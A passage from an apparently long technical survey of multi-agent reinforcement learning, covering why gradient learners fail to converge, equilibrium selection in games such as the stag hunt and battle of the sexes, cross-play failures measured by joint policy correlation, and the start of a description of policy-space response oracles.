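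To see how common this is, they generated games with two agents that each learn two numbers, drawing 1,000 random systems for each choice of costs and controls. Depending on that choice, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradients would avoid. In one example, deviations from the equilibrium grow at a rate of 0.21 in the least stable direction, so with their step size of 0.05, a small deviation doubles about every 66 updates.

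Mazumdar and colleagues found that agents in two of these games started near the equilibrium, moved away and ended up in a repeating cycle around it. Smaller learning steps would not prevent this, because the equilibrium repels the agents even when the steps are infinitely small. The agents' average policies over the cycle did not match the equilibrium either. A quarter is the highest share for any setting they tried, so it is evidence that the problem is not rare, but it doesn't give the rate for mixed-motive games in general.

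### Can any learning rule always find an equilibrium?

Replacing gradient descent with a better learning rule cannot fully solve these problems for independent learners, which know at most their own payoffs and the history of play. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that agents with only this information have no guarantee of converging to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even when the equilibrium is unique, as Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) recount in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*.

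A 2023 impossibility theorem also covers learning rules that use everyone's payoffs. These rules compute all players' next strategies from their current ones, continuously and without randomness. For at least one game with three actions per player, no such rule can converge to the Nash equilibria under a strict definition of convergence, however much computing power it uses.

The reason is that the equilibria of this game form a closed loop, while the space of all strategies has no holes. A successful rule would have to move every strategy onto the loop while leaving those already on it in place. This is impossible for the same reason that a rubber disc can't be pulled onto its own rim without tearing if the rim stays fixed.

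Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom helped prove that theorem, point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the game is degenerate, meaning its loop of equilibria depends on exact coincidences between payoffs. Almost all games lack such coincidences. The theorem's definition of convergence is also demanding. Every equilibrium must be a resting point, and some quantity must keep falling until play reaches one. This quantity must also have the same value at all connected equilibria.

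If play only has to end at some equilibrium, a trivial rule works in every game. The agents choose one equilibrium in advance and move straight towards it, but they can do this only if they already know where it is. Biggar and colleagues prove that computing even one step of this rule for every game would be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, because a single step determines a line that contains the equilibrium, and they give an efficient method for finding any equilibria on a given line.

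Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in this class are outside P, the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently. Biggar and colleagues therefore propose the Impossibility Conjecture: if every game has a rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium and has steps that can be computed efficiently, then P = PPAD. On this view the barrier to learning is computational, because suitable rules exist but agents could not carry them out.

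The conjecture limits the computation per step but not the number of steps. A rule could take simple steps for an astronomically long time, so the known difficulty of finding equilibria doesn't settle whether the conjecture is true. Biggar and colleagues proved related results for a second family of rules and for rules with an efficiently computable measure of progress. Such rules could exist only if other complexity classes that researchers believe are different were equal.

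They also explain why a full proof will be hard. A natural strategy is to assume that an efficient rule exists, query it at a few well-chosen points, and work out an equilibrium from its answers. But an adversary could answer every query using an ordinary rule that anyone can compute, then construct a convergent rule that agrees with all those answers, so the queries would reveal nothing about the equilibrium.

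As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. Soleymani and colleagues did find an obstacle to reaching first-order equilibria, at which no player's gradient points towards an allowed improvement. In their example, two players in a zero-sum game each control three numbers between 0 and 1, and the first-order equilibria form a loop and one separate point. No continuous, deterministic rule can leave all these points fixed and also make the whole set stable and reach it from every starting point. The obstacle is not computational, and small changes to the payoffs do not remove it.

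Their theorem doesn't cover random or discontinuous rules, or rules that converge to only some of the equilibria. The last exception matters because a learning rule rarely treats all equilibria alike. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on an equilibrium's index, which is +1 or −1 in a non-degenerate two-player game. Under a broad class of learning dynamics, an isolated equilibrium can attract nearby play only if its index is +1.

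The two delivery robots at the narrow passage illustrate this. Their game has three equilibria. In two of them, one robot always goes and the other always waits, and both have index +1. In the third, each robot goes with probability 3/14, and the index is −1, so learners that start near this equilibrium should drift away from it. But an index of +1 doesn't guarantee that a particular learning rule will converge, and finding an equilibrium with that index is at least as hard as finding any equilibrium at all.

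### Where learning does settle

In some large classes of games, players who switch to better choices one at a time always settle. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two roads, and the delay on each road in minutes equals the number of cars on it. If 70 drivers take the first road, one of them can switch and cut their delay from 70 minutes to 31. Define a potential by adding 1 + 2 + … + n for each road with n cars. The switch lowers this potential from 2,950 to 2,911, a drop of 39, which equals the minutes the driver saves. Every profitable switch lowers the potential by the time saved, so switching one at a time must end, and it ends with 50 cars on each road.

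This is a congestion game, one kind of potential game, and the argument works for any number of drivers. Sanders and colleagues' finding that learning becomes less stable with more players therefore depends on their random payoffs, which give the players no common function to improve. The drivers can still cycle, depending on how they update. If all 70 drivers on the slower road switch at once, they create a worse jam on the other road, and the next mass switch sends everyone back.

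Learners in a potential game may also avoid some bad equilibria. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) examines equilibria that theorists constructed to show how inefficient selfish play can be, and finds them unstable.

In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies over time can match the equilibrium even when the strategies keep moving. In the xy game with very small steps, the average position over each full circle is the equilibrium. The same is true of some standard learning rules in rock-paper-scissors. The final policy may be easy to exploit, so to use the average, a designer would have to save policies throughout training and pick one at random for each game. This remedy can fail when motives are mixed, as Mazumdar and colleagues' cycles show.

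### No regret and correlated equilibrium

Another guarantee covers any finite game, mixed motives included, but promises less. An agent's regret after T rounds is the difference between what its best single action would have earned and what it actually earned:

regret = max over a of Σₜ uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢᵗ) − Σₜ uᵢ(aᵢᵗ, a₋ᵢᵗ)

Here uᵢ is agent i's payoff, aᵢᵗ is its action in round t, and a₋ᵢᵗ is its co-players' actions in that round. A no-regret algorithm keeps average regret close to zero in the long run, whatever the co-players do. If all the agents use such algorithms, the empirical distribution of their joint actions approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over joint actions from which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action.

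For the two robots, one such distribution has each robot go first half the time while the other waits, as if a traffic light directed them. Each earns 2 on average. If the other robot's behaviour stayed the same, a robot would average −3.5 by always going and 0.5 by always waiting. In the Nash equilibrium where both choose at random, each earns 0.21 on average, so correlation can help both players even when neither intends it.

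When agents learn with low regret, their record of play is guaranteed to approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but their policies may never settle. Gradient descent has low regret under suitable conditions, yet Balduzzi and colleagues stress that its dynamics need not converge to a Nash equilibrium or even stabilise. A game may also have a wide range of coarse correlated equilibria, so knowing that play will end up among them can be of little help in predicting what the agents will do.

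Low regret can also be the wrong goal in a repeated social dilemma. Suppose an agent cooperates with a tit-for-tat co-player for 100 rounds and earns 300. Regret is calculated as if the co-player would have cooperated in all 100 rounds whatever the agent did, so constant defection scores 500 and the agent's regret is 200. But tit-for-tat would have retaliated, and constant defection would have earned 104. An algorithm that minimises this kind of regret gives up cooperation that was in its own interest. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

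Biggar and colleagues suggest replacing the Nash equilibrium as the standard forecast with a game's attractors, the sets of strategies that learning approaches in the long run. They model learning with the replicator dynamic, which corresponds to Galla and Farmer's model with perfect memory and very small steps. The forecast would list each attractor and the probability of reaching it. Whether an efficient algorithm can produce such a list is another open conjecture.

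A sink equilibrium is a group of joint actions that the players cannot leave by switching, one at a time, to actions that give them higher payoffs. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) shows that a sink equilibrium does not always correspond to exactly one attractor, even in two-player games. This disproves a conjecture that would have let researchers identify the attractors from the payoff table. According to work that Soleymani and colleagues cite, no-regret learning can also simulate any computer program, so some questions about its long-run behaviour have no general method of solution.

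### From idealised learners to neural networks

Most of these results assume that agents know their exact gradients or expected payoffs, but deep reinforcement learning agents estimate both from samples. Mazumdar and colleagues argue that sampling does not solve the problem for policy gradients, because methods with unbiased sampling noise follow the same path on average as methods with exact gradients. Sanders and colleagues expect noise to make irregular behaviour more common, though they report that the noisy and noise-free versions of the two-player model did not differ dramatically. In Barfuss and Meylahn's experiments, however, noise helped learners settle on the Pavlov strategy.

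The guarantees for gradient descent as a no-regret method require each agent's loss to be convex, or bowl-shaped, in its own parameters, and neural network losses are not. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a Nash equilibrium may then not exist in the space of parameters, and that gradient methods can at best look for local equilibria, where no agent gains from a small change to its own parameters. Even if training converges, an agent may still have a better policy farther away.

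The clearest evidence that rotation affects real networks comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. In a small test by Balduzzi and colleagues, simultaneous gradient descent failed completely, while their adjusted method converged quickly. The adjustment targets rotation, which suggests that rotation caused much of the failure. But the two networks are adversaries, so the test provides little evidence about how often rotation disrupts learning when agents' interests partly agree.

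Mazumdar and colleagues believe that non-convergence is likely in deep multi-agent learning, since it already occurs in linear systems with two parameters per agent. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it. Deep learning also adds features that could weaken or strengthen the rotation. Many algorithms reward an agent for keeping its choices somewhat random, which should act like memory loss in Galla and Farmer's model. A replay memory has the opposite effect because it keeps old experience in use. Neither setting translates directly into a value of α/β, so a researcher cannot use it to locate a deep agent on the stability map.

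Training curves also do not show whether learning is cycling, chaotic or slowly approaching a stable point. The swings that Lowe and colleagues saw in their game of secret messages could come from any of these. In Sanders and colleagues' simulations, some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled. A better test is to copy a group of agents partway through training, change one copy very slightly, and continue training both with the same random numbers. If the copies' behaviour keeps drifting apart at an exponential rate, training is chaotic. The comparison has to use the agents' actions instead of their parameters, because two networks with very different parameters can behave the same way.

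## Which of many stable outcomes training reaches

Even when learning settles, the result can be hard to predict, because a game may have several stable outcomes. For example, the two delivery robots can settle into a pattern where A always goes first or one where B always does. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* lists this problem, called equilibrium selection, and non-stationarity as the two main difficulties of independent learning.

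### Why zero-sum games escape the problem

A two-player zero-sum game can also have many equilibria, but the players have little reason to care which one they reach. John Nash noted in his 1950 paper *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of such a game. And if each player takes its strategy from a different equilibrium, the two strategies still form an equilibrium.

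*Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) gives a short proof. Player 1 wants a payoff u to be large, and player 2 wants it to be small. If (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria, then

u(x₁, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₂)

The first inequality holds because x₁ is a best response to y₁, and the second because y₂ is a best response to x₂. Swapping the two equilibria gives u(x₂, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₁), so all three payoffs are equal. That means x₂ does as well against y₁ as x₁ does, and y₁ does as well against x₂ as y₂ does, so (x₂, y₁) is an equilibrium too.

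Two developers could train poker agents separately, and if both agents reached an equilibrium, neither would lose anything by playing an agent it hadn't trained with. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, compared standard algorithms on Kuhn poker, a tiny version of the game whose equilibria differ in how often the first player bluffs. One algorithm settled on a bluffing rate of 18% and another on 7%. Both rates give the same expected payoff against a perfect opponent, and against flawed opponents the payoffs differed by less than 0.02.

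Each player has to take its whole strategy from one equilibrium. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that an agent can be highly exploitable if it follows one equilibrium in some positions and a different one in others.

Mixed-motive games generally lack both properties. Robot A earns 3 in the equilibrium where it goes first and 1 in the equilibrium where B does. If each robot takes its strategy from the equilibrium it prefers, both go and each loses 10.

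### The folk theorem

Repeating a game usually adds many more equilibria. If the players are patient enough, an endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium for every combination of average payoffs that they can produce by mixing the outcomes of single rounds, as long as each player gets more than the others can hold it down to. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof.

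In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting, so the equilibria include some very unequal ones. For example, player 2 might cooperate every round while player 1 defects every other round, with both defecting forever if either breaks the pattern. Player 1 then averages 4 per round and player 2 averages 1.5.

Player 2 does better by accepting this pattern than by breaking it. At γ = 0.9, at the start of a round in which player 1 defects, accepting the pattern is worth 14.2 to player 2 and breaking it is worth 10. In the other rounds, the values are 15.8 and 14. If player 1 defected every third or tenth round instead, the payoffs would be different, and mixing such patterns gives payoffs in between.

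The theorem establishes which outcomes can be stable but not which one learners will reach, so knowing the payoffs and the discount factor is not enough to forecast the result. Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms showed some of this variety in outcomes when identical firms settled on different prices.

### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone.

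| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria without randomising: both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Both prefer the stag equilibrium, but learners often fail to reach it.

If the co-player hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns 4q on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is better only if q is above 0.75. For a policy-gradient learner that hunts stag with probability p, the slope of the expected payoff in p is 4q − 3, so p rises when q is above 0.75 and falls when q is below it. When both agents start with the same probability, as two copies of one network do, their probabilities move together. A pair that starts at 0.76 ends up always hunting stag and earning 4 each, while a pair that starts at 0.74 ends up always hunting hare and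 earning 3 each. If the shared starting probability is uniformly random, a quarter of runs reach stag.

Independent random starts make stag less likely. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) proves an upper limit on the chance of reaching stag, which is 44% for these payoffs. In 56% of runs, both agents start with a probability of hunting stag below 0.75, and they always end in hare. Runs always end in stag when both start above 0.75, which happens 6% of the time. In the rest, the agent that starts lower becomes more willing to hunt stag while the other becomes less willing, and the one that starts farther from 0.75 influences the other more. If the agents adjust their probabilities directly and in small steps, they reach stag when their starting probabilities add up to more than 1.5, as they do at 12.5% of all starting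 points.

Neither agent hunts stag alone in either of these equilibria (both hunt stag or both hunt hare), but the payoff for doing so strongly affects which one learners reach. Tang and colleagues tested PPO with payoffs of 4 each when both hunt stag, 3 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and 1 each when both hunt hare. A lone stag hunter lost 5, 20, 50 or 100, depending on the setting. With a loss of 5, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other agent is more than 86% likely to do the same, and with a loss of 100 this threshold rises to 99%. Across ten seeds per setting, the agents rarely learned to hunt stag together, and they did so less often as the loss grew.

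*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes which equilibrium training reaches in terms of basins of attraction. The basin of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning reaches it. In a symmetric game with two actions, the equilibrium with the larger basin is called risk-dominant. In the Stag Hunt here, that is the equilibrium in which both agents hunt hare.

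The learning rule also affects which outcome training reaches. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses a two-stage stag hunt under log-linear learning, where agents usually choose the best response but sometimes make mistakes. In theory, this rule leads to hare as mistakes become rare, and play did concentrate on hare over 100 trials with different seeds. A rule designed to find outcomes that are good for everyone should, in theory, lead to stag in the same game.

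### Making the better outcome easier to reach

Making an agent value its co-player's payoff as well as its own enlarges the basin for stag. With the payoffs in the table, an agent that weights the two equally prefers stag whenever its co-player hunts stag with a probability above 0.375, half the previous threshold. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the basin grows whichever player is made more prosocial in this way. In their two-player experiments, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. But in a five-player game where the least hard-working player determines everyone's result, even several prosocial agents sometimes failed to help.

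Tang and colleagues instead train agents on many versions of the game with random payoffs, then test the resulting policies in the original game. If payoffs and starting points are uniformly random, training on N versions produces the stag policies with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, or 99% for ten versions. The method needs a designer who can train both agents and then choose among the results, and that choice is easy only because both players prefer the stag outcome.

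Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, mapped the basins of a stag hunt by starting agents from 441 points on a grid. Ordinary policy gradients reached stag from 27.0% of them. The share rose to 42.6% when each update also accounted for its effect on the co-player's learning. The additional successes were mostly along the boundary between the basins. But the benefit was unclear in tests with neural networks. In a cooperative cooking game, the median return was zero under every method, and the highest average came from a single successful seed.

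### Three outcomes from ten seeds

Researchers cannot draw the basins for larger games, but they can repeat the training. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) introduces a game in which four crewmates collect fuel for their ship while an impostor, whose identity they don't know, tries to freeze them. At intervals, the players vote on whether to jail someone.

Ten runs that differed only in the random seed ended in three ways. The impostor won mainly by freezing crewmates in five runs, the crew won by voting the impostor out in three, and the crew won mainly by refuelling the ship in two. The runs had similar results at first but soon diverged, and their outcomes then appeared stable.

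Kopparapu and colleagues point out that these outcomes are basins of attraction, not Nash equilibria. The losing side could have had a better reply, but it lost too quickly to gain the experience needed to learn one. Crews that won had learned to recognise the impostor early in training. By the end, agents in all three groups recognised the impostor about equally well, so testing this ability only after training would not have revealed why the runs diverged.

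In these runs, the agents' critics could see every player's role and distance during training, and the agents also practised predicting the roles. Without these aids, all ten runs ended with the impostor winning mainly by freezing. Agreement between seeds can therefore mean that the agents cannot learn the alternatives, even though the game allows them.

### Partners who learned different agreements

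In the stag hunt, the players agree on the best outcome. In the battle of the sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Learners that start at random settle on Bach in half the runs and on Stravinsky in the other half, because the game is symmetric. Every pair succeeds, and each player averages 2.5 across runs. If player 1 from one run is paired with player 2 from another, half the time they choose different concerts and earn nothing, so the average falls to 1.25. This is barely more than the 1.2 each player earns in the equilibrium where both independently pick their favourite with probability 0.6. Testing players only with their original partners would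 not reveal this loss. Joint policy correlation is one measure of it.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study a wider class of such games, which they call bargaining problems. These games have several Pareto-optimal equilibria, where no player can gain without another losing, and the players rank these equilibria differently.

In the symmetric game above, an obvious compromise is to flip a coin that both players can see. This gives each an average of 2.5 and is the fair choice under every impartial standard. Stastny and colleagues therefore concentrate on asymmetric games, where reasonable standards of fairness lead to different choices. In their version, Bach gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 1, while Stravinsky gives both a payoff of 2.

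| Agreement | Average payoffs | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared coin flip | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A developer who wants the highest total payoff would choose Bach, one who cares most about the worse-off player would choose Stravinsky, and one who maximises the product of the payoffs (the Nash bargaining solution) would choose the coin flip. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Even if each developer built a cooperative agent in good faith, the agents could still fail to cooperate with each other.

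### How separately trained agents fail

Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, tested two algorithms designed to produce cooperation. LOLA takes account of how its updates affect the co-player's learning. amTFT, a version of tit-for-tat for complex games, learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing defectors. Its designer chooses the standard of fairness that the cooperative policy should maximise. Over 40 training runs on the repeated concert game, the average payoffs per round were:

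| Agents | Partners from the same run | Partners from different runs |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| amTFT, both maximise the total | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| amTFT, both avoid inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | not applicable | 0.00, 0.00 |

LOLA has no explicit standard of fairness. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, some of its runs settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky, and some on alternating between them, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate when paired. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs still cooperated, because there is one obvious way to do so.

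The zero in the last row is partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers assigned the conflicting standards and discarded runs in which maximising the total had led to the equal outcome. The experiment therefore shows how badly such a disagreement can end, but not how often developers would disagree.

The published paper adds a grid game in which two players can collect a shared coin together, but one benefits more. An agent that avoids inequality sometimes takes another coin to even things out. A partner that maximises the total can mistake this for defection and punish it. The damage from such a mismatch can depend on which player holds which standard. On a scale where 1 is the best result under either standard, mismatched pairs scored 0.12 when player 1 maximised the total and player 2 avoided inequality, but 0.92 when the standards were swapped.

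### Flexible agents and their weakness

Stastny and colleagues address this problem by giving an agent a set of acceptable standards instead of one. If its co-player appears to be following a different standard, the agent picks again from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits no standard in the set. In the grid game, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the agent that had maximised the total became flexible, and to 0.69 when only the other agent did. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common.

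But a flexible agent gives way to a stubborn one. The draft illustrates this with a protocol in which both agents announce which standards they accept, and then follow one chosen at random from the overlap:

| | Player 2 accepts only the highest total | Player 2 accepts only equality | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only the highest total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
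| **Player 1 accepts only equality** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting on the highest total if player 2 is flexible, and player 2 can gain by insisting on equality if player 1 is flexible. If both insist, they get nothing. If the players didn't care which concert they attended, neither would lose anything by being flexible, so the difficulty comes from their conflicting preferences.

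Better training cannot remove all of this loss. Suppose player 1 follows its part of an equilibrium with payoffs of 4 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, while player 2 follows its part of an equilibrium with payoffs of 2 each. Player 1 can get at most 2, because no reply to player 2's policy does better. For the same reason, player 2 can get at most 1. To do better against partners with other standards, an agent needs a policy outside these equilibria, and Stastny and colleagues argue that such a policy can be exploited.

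### Copies of the same language model

Two copies of one language model have an advantage over agents from different training runs because they tend to reason the same way. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how far this helps in about 53,000 game instances with 13 models. Each copy was told that the other players were running the same model, but the copies could not communicate and played only one round. The researchers rotated the action labels to control for a tendency to pick the first option.

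A score of 0 meant that the players did as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 meant the best joint result, and −1 meant the worst. A positive score in a stag hunt may therefore mean no more than that the copies found the better of two equilibria. The smaller open-weight models Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt and in a public goods game.

The same models could do very badly when success required different actions. Several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 in such games, close to the worst possible result. If both copies independently choose the first of two actions with probability p, they choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. The more strongly a model favors one action, the less often its copies differ, and at p = 0.9 they differ only 18% of the time. Two identical delivery robots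 would have the same problem at the passage.

To do better, the copies need something that distinguishes them, such as a rule that player 1 goes first. The two larger hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium baseline in nearly all the two-player games, and may have used their positions as player 1 and player 2 in this way. Separate learners can also break the symmetry by chance during training, as when two of Hughes and colleagues' five agents became the river cleaners.

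Games with larger groups were harder. When four to six players had three actions each, most of the open-weight models scored below the baseline in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the hosted models in these games because of the cost.

### Conventions, messages and fairness rules

A convention selects an equilibrium without discussion. Drivers keep to the right because they expect others to, and on an unfamiliar problem, people may converge on whichever option stands out (a focal point). A focal point works only if the agents describe the options the same way and find the same one prominent. Copies of a model probably meet that condition, but agents from different developers may not. A convention can also favour one side permanently, as "player 1 goes first" does.

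Communication lets agents agree on the spot if they have a channel and understand each other's messages. It works best when they don't mind which equilibrium they choose. When they do, each has a reason to announce a demand and refuse to move. The draft by Stastny and colleagues cites an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a buyer's agent has no authority to pay more than $16,000 for a house. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets the house for $16,000. But if the seller has already made a binding commitment to $19,000, there is no sale. Agents could choose randomly between acceptable agreements, but they would still have to bargain over the odds.

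Developers could instead agree on a fairness rule before training. They would need to know both agents' rewards, which rivals may misreport, and some rules also require the rewards to be on a common scale. For example, multiplying all of player 2's payoffs in the asymmetric concert game by five doesn't change player 2's preferences. But Bach now gives the players 4 and 5, and Stravinsky gives them 2 and 10. The rule that maximises the total now picks Stravinsky instead of Bach, and the rule that favours the worse-off player now picks Bach instead of Stravinsky.

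The product rule still selects the coin flip, because rescaling payoffs doesn't affect it. But under this rule, a player can end up worse off when the available payoffs increase. Choosing between such rules is a question of values. Shcherbinin and colleagues leave that choice to the researcher, who has to specify the preferred equilibrium before training can aim for it.

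## How strategies become fitted to the partners they were trained with

Two agents that always cooperate with each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma may have learned quite different policies. Suppose one plays tit-for-tat and the other cooperates unconditionally. Each earns 3 per round with the other or with a copy of itself, so the two policies can't be told apart by these rewards. But over 100 rounds against an agent that always defects, tit-for-tat earns 99, while the unconditional cooperator earns nothing and lets the defector earn 500.

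The agents ended up with different responses to defection because neither had any practice with it. During training, an agent encounters only the situations that it and its current partners create, and each situation affects its policy in proportion to how often it occurs. If the partners never defect, the agent's response to defection is whatever its neural network happens to produce after learning from other situations. Random exploration provides some practice early on, but most training schedules reduce exploration over time.

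*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) isolates this effect with a small guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the animal can be identified by whether the number is odd or even. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

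With ten buttons there would be twenty bulbs, but an Alice that always presses the same button lights only two of them. Bob then learns what only those two bulbs mean. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs separately, and the agents succeeded with their own partners but often failed with others. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every Alice. Alice and Bob never needed to agree on a code, because the rule about odd and even numbers was the same in every run.

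### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of this dependence called joint policy correlation. To compute it, they repeat the training several times with different seeds, pair player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run, and record each pair's average total reward over 100 episodes.

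For example, suppose three runs of the symmetric concert game settle on Bach, Stravinsky and Bach. The total payoffs are:

| | Player 2 from run 1 | Player 2 from run 2 | Player 2 from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 from run 1** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Player 1 from run 2** | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Player 1 from run 3** | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, and all the other cells hold pairs of strangers. If D is the mean of the diagonal and O the mean of the other cells, the proportional loss is

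loss = (D − O) / D

Here D is 5 and O is 1.67, so the loss is 67%.

Lanctot and colleagues applied the measure to independent learners in three grid games. Each agent sees only the nearby part of the map, mostly what is in front of it. In laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with its beam, and the target moves to a new starting place. In their version of Gathering, agents collect apples and cannot tag each other. In Pathfind, both agents earn a point when both have reached their destinations.

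| Game | Trained together | From different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(For the middle map, the paper prints a loss of 62.5%, which does not match its own averages.)

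The agents in each row all learned with the same algorithm, game and settings. Even so, changing only the seed of the partner's training run reduced a pair's reward by almost three quarters on the largest map.

The games differ in how much an agent's best behaviour depends on its partner. In Gathering and Pathfind, an agent collects apples or walks to its own destination and can mostly ignore the other, which Lanctot and colleagues presume is why they found no problem there. In laser tag, an agent has to find the other before it can score. An agent loses no points when it is hit, so a pair can raise its total by meeting often. Agents that train together probably learn where to expect each other, but a stranger turns up elsewhere. This would also explain why the loss grew on larger maps, where agents see a smaller share of the area and have to rely more on where they expect the other to be.

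In mixed-motive games, the measure can hide one player's loss because it adds up both players' rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn a total of 6 per round, while a cooperator and a defector earn 5. The total falls by only 17%, even though the cooperator's payoff falls from 3 to 0. Lanctot and colleagues recommend calculating the loss separately for each player in games where the players have different roles, and this also helps whenever one player can exploit the other.

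### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible conventions

Two agents trained separately can fail together because one leads the other into situations it never practised, as in the button game, or because they learned incompatible conventions, as in the concert game. A high loss does not show which happened. Gessler and colleagues separated the two causes in Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a kitchen and a reward for each dish they deliver.

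They first trained ten agents in ordinary self-play. They then trained another ten whose practice episodes began from a wider range of situations. To collect these, they paired agents from different runs and saved every tenth state of the resulting games, repeating the process ten times during training. Each agent still practised only with itself, so it had no chance to form a convention with the others. The average scores were:

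| Kitchen layout | Ordinary training, same run | Ordinary training, different runs | Wider starts, same run | Wider starts, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, the wider range of starting positions removed almost all of the gap, so unfamiliar situations must have caused most of it. A gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring and 44 points in Counter Circuit, though no pairing failed completely any more.

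Agents can become fitted to their training partners even in the Cramped Room, where strangers did well. Gessler and colleagues played with agents that other researchers had trained for this kitchen, and put plates on several counters, which the agents' usual partners presumably did not do. Some agents stood in a corner and others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down, although they all had the skills to keep making soup.

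Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which one cook knows the recipe and has to convey it to the other, or in which the two have to work out a code during play. Agents trained from a wide range of situations still coordinated poorly in these layouts. The cooks share a reward, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. When motives are mixed, wider training could teach an agent how to react to an unexpected defection, but not which of several possible agreements a stranger will insist on.

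### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues' own remedy is to train each agent against a mixture of policies. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), works as follows:

1. Give each player a set that contains one policy, which acts at random.
2. Let every combination of stored policies play, and record the average payoffs in a table. The table describes a small game in which each move is a whole policy.
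3. Solve this small game. The solution, called a meta-strategy, gives each player a probability for each of its stored policies.
4. Train one new policy per player by reinforcement learning. In every episode, the co-players use stored policies drawn at random from their meta-strategies.
5. Add the new policies to the sets and return to step 2.

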